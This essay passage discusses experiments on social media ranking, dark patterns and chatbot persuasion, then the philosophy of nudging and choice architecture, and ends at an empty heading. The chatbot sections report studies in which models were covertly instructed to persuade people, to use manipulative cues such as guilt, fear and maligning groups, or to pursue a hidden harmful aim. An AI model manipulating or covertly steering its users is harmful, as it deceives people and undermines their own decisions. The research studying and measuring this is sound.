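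Suppose a woman has just found out that she is pregnant and wants a week to think before she talks to anyone. An acquaintance who presses her with good arguments for one option wrongs her, because it is not the acquaintance's place to do so. George Tsai argues that giving people reasons too early can show distrust in their ability to reason and intrude on their deliberation. Now suppose nobody approaches her, but her browsing leads the recommender system behind her feed to predict that she may be making this decision. The system shows her a careful, accurate video in which an influencer she admires argues for one option. The influencer made the video for a general audience and may have done nothing wrong. The system still brought a stranger's arguments into a private decision that week, and a ranking based on predicted engagement would place the video higher because of her interest in it.

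## How far feeds, interfaces and chatbots change behaviour and opinion

In randomised experiments, the effects of feeds, interfaces and chatbots on what people do and think range from almost nothing to a great deal, depending on what the researchers changed, what they measured and how soon they measured it. Whether a feed wrongs someone is a separate question, because bringing a stranger's arguments into her private decision may wrong her even if she scrolls past them.

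### What ranking by engagement selects

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one. For 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then judged all the tweets in random order. The comparison accounts for whom each user follows, so following angry people would not by itself explain any extra anger in the ranked feed.

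The ranked tweets were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers normally vary), and more partisan and more hostile to the opposing political side by 0.24 each. A rise of 0.24 would take a tweet from the middle of the range to about the 59th percentile, and a rise of 0.47 to about the 68th. The ranked tweets also left readers feeling somewhat worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations.

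Readers reported more happiness with the ranked feed than with the chronological one, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected them to be happier and less angry, since companies test whether their designs bring people back. When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one, readers slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06, but liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed keeps people on the service for longer. For political tweets, at least, the ranking seems to have fitted users' habits better than what they said they wanted.

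The researchers also built a feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. Asking people what they want may therefore not make a feed less one-sided. However, the ten tweets were chosen from only about twenty, which may have included few civil posts from opponents.

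The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They also reacted to single tweets, and these reactions may not last.

### Turning the ranking on and off

Earlier experiments had suggested that feeds hardly affect political views. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, reviews four papers by researchers at Meta and independent academics, who studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. In one, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues moved consenting users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. The users spent much less time on both services. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Yet Guess and colleagues detected no effect on political attitudes or polarisation.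 Garcia takes the four papers as evidence that changing feeds has limited power to reduce polarisation.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a narrower change on X during the 2024 campaign. Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to flag posts in their feeds with at least four of eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, such as support for partisan violence. For a week, the extension moved flagged posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others' feeds. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

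Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare each difference to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The estimates are imprecise, and the true effects could be as small as 0.2 degrees. But showing fewer hostile posts and showing more moved feelings in opposite directions, as expected if the posts were responsible. In the version published in *Science* in 2025, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* reports no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans.

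About three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The change also had no measurable effect on how much they used the platform, although companies act on differences far too small for a study of this size to detect. The researchers last measured opinions the day after the week ended, so they do not know how long the effect lasted.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's own ranked feed or its chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Some users therefore had to switch, in one direction or the other, while the rest kept the feed they already had.

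Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative in their views on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25 per cent of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the other way had no detectable effect on political views. Neither switch measurably changed which party people supported or how they felt about the opposing party.

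Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to changes in whom people follow. X's ranking showed more posts from conservatives and political activists, and 58 per cent fewer from news organisations. People new to the ranking began to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would still see after turning it off. The researchers confirmed that the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranking contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts.

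People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users. In this study they were slightly older and more educated, and they may have wanted more control. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could observe but acknowledge that others may remain. The results also depend on how X ranked posts in 2023, and X has since changed its ranking.

### Why the feed experiments disagree

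The table summarises the experiments that changed people's feeds.

| Service and year | Change to the feed | Length | Political effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranking off | Up to three months | None detected |
| X, 2023 | Ranking off | Seven weeks | None detected |
| X, 2023 | Ranking on | Seven weeks | Views on policy and news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
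| X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved down | One week | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party |
| X, 2024 | Hostile posts added | One week | 2.5 degrees colder to the other party |

Turning a ranking off doesn't fully undo its effects if people keep following the accounts they found through it. The 2020 result therefore neither proves nor rules out that Facebook's ranking influenced its users years earlier.

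A switch to a chronological feed also changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. In the study by Guess and colleagues, users saw less incivility on Facebook but more untrustworthy content. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the kind of post they thought responsible for hostility, which made an effect easier to find.

Results also depend on which outcome is measured. Party loyalty changes slowly, while opinions about a recent court case or a foreign leader are less settled. This may be why Gauthier and colleagues found that such opinions changed but party loyalty did not. But it cannot explain why feelings towards the other party changed in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment and not in Gauthier and colleagues'. A likelier reason is that changing a feed setting alters a user's exposure to hostile posts much less than removing nine tenths of them, as Piccardi and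 colleagues did.

Other experiments have taken people off a service. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Unlike a change of ranking, leaving also removes the posts of every account a person follows.

### Interfaces and single choices

In experiments published in 2021 as *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered American adults a data protection plan of doubtful value. One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw mild dark patterns, such as a button that labelled acceptance as "recommended", and were more than twice as likely to sign up as the first group. A third group also had to get through several more screens before they could decline, and were almost four times as likely to sign up as the first.

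The aggressive version provoked a backlash, but the mild one did not, so a company might prefer the mild version even though it wins fewer customers. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild version. The plan did not exist, so the experiment could not show how many people would have cancelled after the first bill.

These effects, like those of the Netflix trial and the phone-limit experiment, look much larger than those of a changed feed, although minutes, sign-ups and opinions have no common scale. A plausible reason is that an interface only has to affect one tap, at the moment the user makes it, while a political opinion rests on years of experience and on what friends and family think, and a feed supplies only some of that.

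### Manipulative cues and changed minds

Chatbot experiments can measure separately how often a system uses manipulative methods and how often people change their minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine such experiments, run by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement and marked a position on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards with one-sided arguments, while the others chatted with the company's own Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side.

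In one version, the instructions gave the model this goal but told it not to deceive people or invent facts. In the other, they told it to use manipulative cues. Afterwards, participants marked their position again and decided whether to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their pay.

The researchers looked for eight cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency, and "othering and maligning", or casting a group as bad outsiders. In the conversations about public policy, another language model flagged at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the goal.

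The next table shows the share of participants who changed sides, calculated from the study's results. It includes only those who initially disagreed with the position the cards or the chatbot argued for.

| Source of the arguments | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 31% | 35% | 46% |
| Chatbot with only a goal | 46% | 62% | 41% |
| Chatbot told to manipulate | 49% | 65% | 55% |

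In public policy, instructions to manipulate more than tripled the rate of cues but raised the share who changed sides by only three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Almost the same share signed a petition in both cases (40 and 39 per cent), compared with 34 per cent for the cards. In health, however, the instructions clearly increased the number of people who changed sides. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so they cannot tell whether cues account for the difference.

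People were more likely to move towards the chatbot's position in conversations where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information, and less likely in those where it appealed to fear or guilt.

There are several possible reasons why the frequency of cues did not reliably predict success:

- Both versions of the chatbot argued for one side at length, which can change minds without any cues.
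- A cue can backfire if the user notices it, as when someone recognises a guilt trip and digs in.
- Cause and effect may run the other way, because a model might turn to fear when a user is already resisting.
- The count was imprecise. The model that did the counting was 95 per cent accurate on clear examples, but on a set of difficult ones it agreed with human judges only 57 per cent of the time.

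The chatbot had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health, where participants found it repetitive and less knowledgeable. Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, for example, they were more willing to act, though their existing views strengthened less. The charities, funds and supplements were all invented, so nobody came to real harm, and people with real savings at stake might behave differently.

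### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Factual claims seem to predict a chatbot's persuasiveness better than manipulative cues do. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in *Science* by Kobi Hackenburg and others, which found that filling replies with facts did more to persuade people than using a larger model or tailoring the message to the individual.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations, most of them about British policies. On a 100-point scale, the chatbots moved opinion by about 14 points more than a neutral chat did, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary people recruited online, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters. The debaters included four world champions and had three weeks' notice, paid research time and cash bonuses. After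 about eight hours of coaching with the chatbot that had outperformed them, they reached only 9.7 points.

The chatbots lost their advantage and did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers made them match a debater's length and speed. They sent replies of about 50 words after a minute and a half, instead of nearly 300 words immediately, and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

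Chatbots do not necessarily succeed by rational persuasion, even though people can assess the claims they make. The total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect their conversation partner of making things up. Someone who is persuaded after hearing 37 claims in 15 minutes may have assessed very few of them.

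Chatbots also raised more money than human canvassers in a further experiment, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a chatbot increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased them by 6.6 pence.

Most of the change in opinion faded. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after four and a half months.

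### Eight weeks of covert argument and one open conversation

In those experiments, the researchers made sure that a persuasive conversation took place, but in ordinary use somebody has to raise the subject. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and paid 3,160 Americans to use it. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. The other users had an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds on the same policy.

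The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues estimate that these effects would correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points in a vote on the policy. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, though a more sensitive scale detected a small effect.

Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of users never encountered it, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But users whose earlier conversations had offered more openings were no more persuaded, even though they encountered the argument more than twice as often. A typical covert conversation contained only 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one, so the argument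 may have been too brief to persuade.

The timing probably also matters. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but a user might have met the covert argument weeks before the final survey. Users who had an opening in the last 24 hours showed a larger effect, of 0.099, though they were not a random group. The 21 points would probably have shrunk with time too, judging by how much Hackenburg and colleagues' effects faded.

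The covert argument was partly visible to users, who rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that argued harder would risk losing customers, but it could also use methods the researchers did not try, such as training a model specifically to persuade. On the other hand, the researchers chose a little-discussed policy, where opinions should be easy to change, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week.

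The open conversation had the larger effect even though its participants could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, so influence can be strong without being hidden.

Disclosure can still greatly reduce a chatbot's influence if it reveals that the chatbot is working against the user. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some used an interface that labelled manipulative tactics as they appeared and explained what the chatbot might be trying to achieve, and their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's aim. The experiment comes close to running Dowding and Oprea's hypothetical disclosure test, and it suggests that much of the influence depended on people not knowing what the chatbot was doing. But all the participants had a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment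 does not show whether the labels would also put people off honest advice.

### What a measured effect leaves open

Suppose two people each move from 30 to 70 on a scale of support for a new railway, one after learning accurate figures about journey times and the other after believing figures that a chatbot made up. An experiment that measures only opinions records the same change for both. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it includes people who changed their minds in response to a good argument.

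An attempt at manipulation can also fail. If a chatbot tells a user that she will be to blame for other people's suffering and she ignores it, a survey of opinions will show no effect, but she may still have reason to complain. A company that tested only whether users changed their minds would approve a chatbot that tried to manipulate every user and failed.

Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring not only change but also whether the claims were true, whether the effect persists after disclosure, and whether people are still content with their decision a month later. Someone must still decide which of these results would make the influence illegitimate.

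An experiment can overstate or understate effects depending on how long it lasts. A survey straight after a conversation overstates effects that fade, as most of the chatbots' effects did. But an experiment lasting a week or two can miss effects that build up, such as those of following new accounts, or that persist, such as the extra late-night use after the bedtime-reminder campaign in China.

Changing individual feeds also leaves the rest of the service as it was. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking affects what people write, because writers learn which posts get attention. The chronological feeds that researchers use for comparison contain posts by people who have learned this. If X stopped rewarding hostile posts for everyone, its users might write fewer of them, and the effect could be much larger than two degrees. To find out, researchers would have to change the ranking for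 whole communities, including the people who post.

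## Whether the design of a choice architecture can be judged right or wrong

Even an experiment on whole communities would show only how a ranking affects people, not whether anyone did wrong by building it. Some people doubt that a design can be right or wrong at all. The question is hard partly because judging "the design" can mean several things.

A road junction where drivers keep crashing is dangerous whether an engineer designed it or it grew out of a cattle track. If an engineer designed it, whether she did wrong depends on what she knew and wanted when she drew the plans. If the council later reads ten years of crash reports and leaves the junction as it is, the councillors are responsible for that decision, even if they had no part in the design.

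People can judge a digital service's environment, the act of designing it, or the policy of keeping it once the company knows its effects. Autoplay could be a bad environment for tired viewers even if its designer only wanted to save people from having to use the remote control. Keeping it might become wrong once the company learned how many viewers had meant to stop. Most arguments against judging designs apply to only one of these judgements.

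### The argument that some arrangement is unavoidable

Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example is Carolyn, who runs the cafeterias for a group of schools. Pupils tend to take the food they notice first, so she influences them wherever she puts it. She could arrange the food at random, to make a profit, or to benefit the pupils, either by her own judgment or by theirs. Since she has to choose some arrangement, Thaler and Sunstein call many objections to nudging "a literal nonstarter".

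In *Nudging and Choice Architecture*, Sunstein writes that it is pointless to object to choice architecture as such, because even the weather nudges people, but he accepts that people can reasonably object to particular nudges. Someone can therefore object to autoplay without objecting to choice architecture in general.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the argument with an example. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He uses this as cover to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse Jones. Likewise, the fact that people cannot escape accidental influences does not by itself justify deliberate ones. *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* describes a similar reply from critics of nudging, who accept that choice architecture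 is inevitable but deny that this justifies shaping choices on purpose.

Jones could have stood still, but *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view* (Ivanković and Moles, 2025) argues that some designers cannot avoid knowingly steering people, even by doing nothing. In one example, Carolyn is so expert that she can predict what her customers will eat under every layout, including the one that would result if she did nothing. If a customer complains that she is steering him, she can reply that she would knowingly steer him whatever she did. Naïve Bill, who has had a week's training, understands the effect of only one layout. The customer has a stronger complaint against him because he could have refrained from using that layout.

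Carolyn loses her job after a protest, and her replacements happen to recreate her layout without understanding its effects. James, who is as expert as she was, then arrives, sees what the layout does and leaves it in place. Ivanković and Moles find no significant moral difference between his inaction and her action. They argue that when someone can reliably predict the effects of every option, the fact that nobody arranged a layout on purpose does not count in its favour.

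This limits the subway reply without refuting it. Suppose the train lurches and Jones has to step left or right, knowing that either step will push somebody off. We could not blame him for knowingly pushing someone, but we could blame him for stepping left because his rival was standing there. Having to choose between influences does not excuse choosing one for a bad reason. Ivanković and Moles can agree, because their argument leaves open which effects a designer ought to prefer.

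Their argument also makes it harder to excuse a policy of keeping a design. A company that runs A/B tests knows much more about its layouts than Bill did, so it cannot defend an old default by saying that it left things alone. It may be able to predict how many minutes of viewing a five-second countdown will add without knowing how many viewers wanted to stop, but that ignorance is a poor excuse if the company could have asked them.

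### Neutral orders, missing intentions and users who stay

Another argument is that nobody can call a ranking biased without an unbiased one to compare it with. Alphabetical order favours companies whose names come early in the alphabet, and chronological order favours people who post often. Franck and Peitz (2026) agree in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power* that an unfiltered or unordered list is the wrong benchmark, because selecting and ordering are part of the service. The natural-drift baseline for preference shifts has a similar weakness, because there are many ways to do without a recommender.

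But people can compare rankings with one another. Franck and Peitz illustrate this with a simple scoring rule:

Score = v − αp

Here v is the platform's estimate of what an offer is worth to the user, p is its price, and α determines how much the price counts. Suppose one hotel room is worth £150 to a traveller and costs £120, while another is worth £130 and costs £80. If α is 0, the more expensive room ranks first, scoring 150 to the other's 130. If α is 1, the cheaper room ranks first, scoring 50 to the other's 30. The order switches when α passes 0.5.

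If the rooms cost the hotels the same to provide, setting α to 1 ranks them only by what travellers gain, and setting it to 0 gives travellers' and hotels' gains equal weight. Each order has a purpose that the platform can state, though neither is neutral. A traveller who had been promised the best deal for her money could fairly complain if the £120 room came first.

A company might instead say that nobody intended the effect. That can be a good defence of the act of designing, but it is a weak defence of the environment and no defence of keeping the design once the effect is known. In *Commercial Online Choice Architecture*, Nys and Engelen (2022) consider companies that say they only wanted to sell things, not to weaken anybody's self-control. They reply that a company commits a foreseeable wrong if its design predictably undermines some users' autonomy, and commits that wrong wilfully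 if it also targets people it knows to be vulnerable.

The last argument is that users choose to stay. Sunstein (2015) argues in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* that nudges leave human agency intact because they preserve freedom of choice. A video company could say the same about a feature that takes one tap to stop. Nys and Engelen discuss a market version of this argument, based on Adam Smith's remark that butchers and bakers feed us out of regard for their own interest. In this version, buyer and seller each get what they want, and either can walk away.

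However, people who stay with a service do not necessarily approve of every feature. Nys and Engelen add that customers often arrive without fixed preferences, so a clever design can help create the preference it then satisfies. In their introduction, Jongepier and Klenk admit that one of them has installed screen-time warnings but happily dismisses them to keep scrolling, while the other deleted email from a phone and now logs in through the browser. Installing the warning was as much a choice as dismissing it, so the fact that users choose does not settle which choice a designer should respect.

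Staying on a platform is still some evidence of what people want. Nys and Engelen themselves call it "a rather poor excuse" when a binge-watcher says she never really wanted to watch, because giving in may reveal something she cares about.

### Manipulating a person and manipulating a situation

A company might also admit that it arranges its users' surroundings but deny that it manipulates the users themselves. An example from Rudinow illustrates the distinction. A malingerer wants a bed in a psychiatric ward, so he convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer takes him to hospital and asks the psychiatrist to admit him. She isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules require her to do what the officer asks. The malingerer manipulated the officer by giving him a false belief, but he got what he wanted from the psychiatrist without changing her beliefs.

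The political scientist William Riker called this second kind of manoeuvre "heresthetic", which he described as "structuring the world so you can win". His examples include gerrymandering, which is drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Barnhill similarly distinguishes changing a person's attitudes directly from changing her options or situation. Mills goes further and reserves the word "manipulation" for certain morally dubious ways of altering the internal, subjective side of a choice.

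Even offline, it is hard to separate changing a person's situation from influencing their mind directly. A man who threatens to end a friendship unless he gets his way changes his friend's situation, since she can no longer refuse him and keep the friendship, but he also acts on her feelings as directly as a liar acts on beliefs. Iago deceives Othello by leaving a handkerchief where it will be found, which changes only Othello's surroundings.

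It is harder still with software, because a designer can reach users only by changing what is on their screens. One way to sort the cases is to ask whether a change would affect someone with unlimited attention and perfect self-control. The hospital's rules would still bind such a psychiatrist. If a newspaper accepts cancellations only by phone, cancelling would still take such a reader twenty minutes. But a pale grey "no" button would make no difference to her, and she could stop autoplay with one tap. A single cancellation page can include both kinds of obstacle.

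A recommender system can also arrange a different situation for each user, based on how that user has responded before. The malingerer could not change the hospital's rules. If he could have rewritten them for each psychiatrist after studying her weaknesses, the difference between changing her situation and influencing her mind would have mattered much less.

The distinction affects what to call a design more than whether to object to it. Gerrymandering, for example, does not influence how voters think, yet many people think it is wrong.

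### Designers whose aims differ from their users'

Nys and Engelen define a commercial online choice architecture as an online environment that a private company designs to make money. On Booking.com or YouTube, for example, the user wants a room or a video, and the company wants revenue. Nys and Engelen think such environments are often tools of manipulation, partly because they hide this difference in aims. Netflix's "because you watched" row, for instance, makes the service seem to be all about the viewer.

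They argue that accounts of manipulation focus too much on the means of influence. Such accounts can be too broad, covering even a contagious yawn, and they set too high a standard for decisions. If non-rational influence were enough to discredit a decision, it would discredit most of the decisions that people rightly respect, such as marrying someone on a hunch. Manipulation is objectionable because one person exploits another's hunches to serve the manipulator's own purposes.

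According to Nys and Engelen, a commercial design can affect autonomy in three ways. A gambling site undermines it by strengthening an urge that some customers wish they didn't have. An online shop may respect it by steering a vegetarian from one meatless meal to another, because her commitment allows many different meals and no layout will make her buy meat. A fitness app may promote it by getting a user to go for a run she had planned. Nys and Engelen find something wrong in all three cases, because the company cares about the customer's autonomy only as far as this is profitable.

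The objection that a company is indifferent to its users' autonomy applies to the company's attitude, and so to the act of designing, but it is much less convincing as a criticism of the environment. If a charity and a company released identical fitness apps, a runner would get the same help from both. Adam Smith's baker also works out of self-interest, not concern for his customers' autonomy. Indifference seems to matter most as a warning, since a company that helps users only because it is profitable has no reason to continue when something else becomes more profitable.

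### Judging where attention goes

A design can also be criticized for directing attention badly, even if it manipulates no one. Simon pointed out in 1971 that plentiful information makes attention scarce, and philosophers such as Sebastian Watzl have since worked on an ethics of attention. A lifeguard who spends the afternoon watching videos has failed the swimmers even if none of them gets into trouble. If people can owe one another attention, it makes sense to ask what they attend to, how much, in what way and why.

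Suppose a woman's friend posts that his father has died. Few people react to such posts, so the ranking puts it below forty comedy clips, and the woman never sees it. Nobody has deceived or pressured her, and she enjoyed the clips. But she missed news a good friend would want to see, and a different ranking would have shown it to her.

Some philosophers worry that even a feed designed with good intentions could make people worse at noticing what matters, because they would get less practice at it. There is little evidence for this. A 2009 study found that people who often use several media at once are more easily distracted, but they may use several media because they are easily distracted.

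This kind of judgement is difficult to apply to a whole service, because people's obligations to one another depend on relationships that a company knows little about. Someone who opens an app to rest for ten minutes may also not want it to rank her obligations.

### Four standards for judging a design

A critic who thinks that designs can be right or wrong still needs a standard. Four candidates are:

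- **Reflection:** whether the user would endorse the influence if she thought about it calmly.
- **Disclosure:** whether the influence would still work if she knew how it worked and what it was for.
- **Salience:** whether it makes the reasons relevant to her choice stand out.
- **Independent advice:** whether it matches what an adviser with no stake in her decision would recommend.

The salience standard can draw on Noggle's idea that attention goes wrong when people focus too much on something less relevant to the choice. His later paper, *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018), points out that some nudges do not work by giving people more or better information. The last standard comes from Franck and Peitz's *Recommendation Power* (2026), which contrasts an independent-advice benchmark with fifteen other objectives that may lead a platform to depart from it, including sponsorship and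 keeping users engaged.

Two designs show how the standards differ. One is autoplay, which starts another video at eleven o'clock, when the woman on the sofa had planned to stop. The other is a shopping site's ranking of results when she searches for running shoes. The top result is a £110 pair that is worth £120 to her. Its maker paid for the position, and the word "sponsored" appears in small grey letters. Further down is an £85 pair that is worth £125 to her because it fits better.

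| Standard | Late-night autoplay | Sponsored top result | What the critic needs to know about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Fails | Unclear | Her plans, and which of her desires she stands by |
| Disclosure | Probably passes | Probably fails | What she does once she is informed |
| Salience | Fails | Fails | Which facts matter to this choice |
| Independent advice | Depends on the question | Fails | Her tastes, needs and budget, and what else she could do with her time |

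Autoplay fails the reflection standard for this viewer because she had already decided not to watch another episode. Whether the shoe ranking passes depends on what she reflects on. She might well accept advertising in exchange for a free service and still object to finding the worse pair at the top of her search results.

Asking whether an influence would still work if disclosed gives nearly the opposite results. Autoplay passes because it would probably still work on a tired viewer who understood it, though passing does not help her. The shopping site's paid ranking fails because the shopper would probably scroll down if the site told her that the maker had paid for first place and that a cheaper pair would fit her better. However, De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that people may find a nudge easy to resist even if it is not transparent.

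Autoplay fails the salience standard because the countdown draws attention to the next episode and away from the alarm set for half past six. The countdown might pass on a free Saturday, when the alarm would be irrelevant. The sponsored result fails because the top position draws her attention to a pair of shoes for a reason unrelated to her feet. If the maker of the £85 pair had bought the position, her attention would have gone to the right shoes by luck. That result would be acceptable for her, but the policy of selling the position would be no better.

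An independent adviser would recommend the £85 pair, which leaves her £40 better off instead of £10. With autoplay, the adviser's recommendation depends on what she asks. The next episode may be the ideal answer if she wants to know what to watch next, but a sensible adviser would tell her to go to bed if she wants to know whether to watch anything. Recommender systems usually answer the first question, so a system could keep her up every night even if its recommendations were excellent.

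Franck and Peitz also note that a critic can compare rankings while holding sellers' behaviour fixed, or allow for sellers to change their prices or leave the market in response. The two comparisons can lead to different conclusions about whether a practice harms consumers. For example, a ban on paid positions might improve today's list but make it harder for a new shoemaker to get noticed. It is therefore easier to judge what an independent adviser would put first today than which ranking rule would be best for shoppers in the long run.

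### When easier checking makes recommendations worse

Making recommendations easier to check can make matters worse, although the disclosure standard might suggest that it would solve the problem of the shoes. Gao and Ma (2026) prove this in *Recommendations with Costly Verification* for a recommender that commits to a policy in advance and customers who differ in how burdensome they find checking.

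In an invented example, a site earns the same commission on every sale. Of every 100 pairs of shoes it could recommend, 60 suit the customer and 40 do not, and buying an unsuitable pair costs her £9. Half the customers are careful and can check a recommendation for £3 worth of effort, while the other half never check.

If the site recommends the 60 suitable pairs and 30 unsuitable ones, a third of its recommendations are unsuitable. The expected loss from trusting a recommendation is £3, so even careful customers don't check, and each customer buys 90 pairs. If the site recommended all 100 pairs, careful customers would check and buy only 60, which would reduce the average number bought per customer to 80. The site therefore stops at 30 unsuitable recommendations.

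Now suppose a new tool cuts the cost of checking to £1. To keep careful customers from checking, the site could make at most 7.5 bad recommendations, for average sales of 67.5. It sells more, an average of 80, if it gives up on their trust and recommends everything. Bad recommendations then rise from 30 to 40, and the customers who never check are worse off.

Gao and Ma find that this cannot happen if the recommender cannot commit to a policy. If it can commit, whether this happens depends on how checking costs vary between customers. It can happen, for example, when some customers are sophisticated and others are naive. A design that would fail the disclosure test therefore may not improve just because some users become better informed.

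### Knowing enough about the users

The standards also differ in how much personal information they require. A company can apply the disclosure standard without knowing anything about users' values, by showing a random group of them a full explanation and seeing whether they act differently. The reflection standard requires much more information, such as when a viewer has to get up and whether she regretted last night's viewing. A company that collected this information to protect her could also use it to exploit her.

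However, judging a policy doesn't require information about each person. Suppose 100 people are still watching at eleven at night, and a survey suggests that about 30 of them had meant to stop. If those 30 each lose an hour's sleep because of autoplay, they lose 30 hours in total. A screen that waited for a tap would delay the other 70 by perhaps three seconds each per episode, or three and a half minutes in total. Some of the 70 may also dislike the interruption, and a critic should count that too. The company can make this comparison without knowing which viewers are the 30.

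## The power to arrange other people's choices and what could justify it

A company that weighed the lost sleep of 30 viewers against a few seconds' delay for the other 70 might reach a fair answer. It would still have decided for 100 people who had no say, and the same decision might determine how millions of others end their evenings. People can therefore ask both whether the design is good and what entitles the company to choose it for them.

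### Two meanings of "normative power"

In moral and legal philosophy, a normative power is the ability to change what people must or may do. Raz (2019), in *Normative Powers (revised)*, analyses it as the ability to change "a normative condition". Someone who promises to wash a friend's car, for example, acquires a duty to wash it. Pruss (2022), in *Normative powers*, explains that on Raz's view the promise does not cause the duty as a push causes a fall. On one reading, making the promise is part of what it is to be obliged. A user exercises the same kind of power when she clicks "I agree" and gives an app permission to use her viewing history.

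Clicking "I agree" changes permissions only if it amounts to consent. Raz defines consent partly by what people believe they are doing. *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent* gives his example of visitors to a park who have read that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. They can consent to the rules even if they enter only to enjoy themselves, as long as they believe that entering will bind them. Likewise, a user who clicks "I agree" only to reach a video may consent if she believes the click binds her, but not if she thinks the button merely closes a window.

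Manipulation may also invalidate consent that looks complete. Suppose a company tells a user that its app needs her contacts to work, when the company only wants to sell them. She clicks to agree, but the company has a weak claim to have her permission. Private law treats contracts obtained by fraud or undue influence similarly.

In a looser sense, "normative power" means the capacity of a technical design to set what people normally do. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that software code, which is always made by people, regulates behaviour much as law does. In *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, Hildebrandt adds that those who build and deploy a recommender system determine what types of options its users have. If a messaging app lets people forward a message to only five others at a time, forwarding to five becomes normal, though nobody has acquired a duty. Chang (2020)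 observes in *Do We Have Normative Powers* that promising and consenting seem to require one person to communicate their will to another, whereas a design can set what people do without telling them anything.

The claim that autoplay has made three episodes a normal evening's viewing uses the looser sense, and viewing records could confirm or refute it. Such records couldn't establish that users have agreed to autoplay or that they must obey a platform's posting rules, because those claims use Raz's sense. Confusing the two senses makes a company's position look stronger than it is. If 95 per cent of users leave data sharing switched on, sharing is normal, but it doesn't follow that 95 per cent have permitted it.

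### Nudges that adapt to each person

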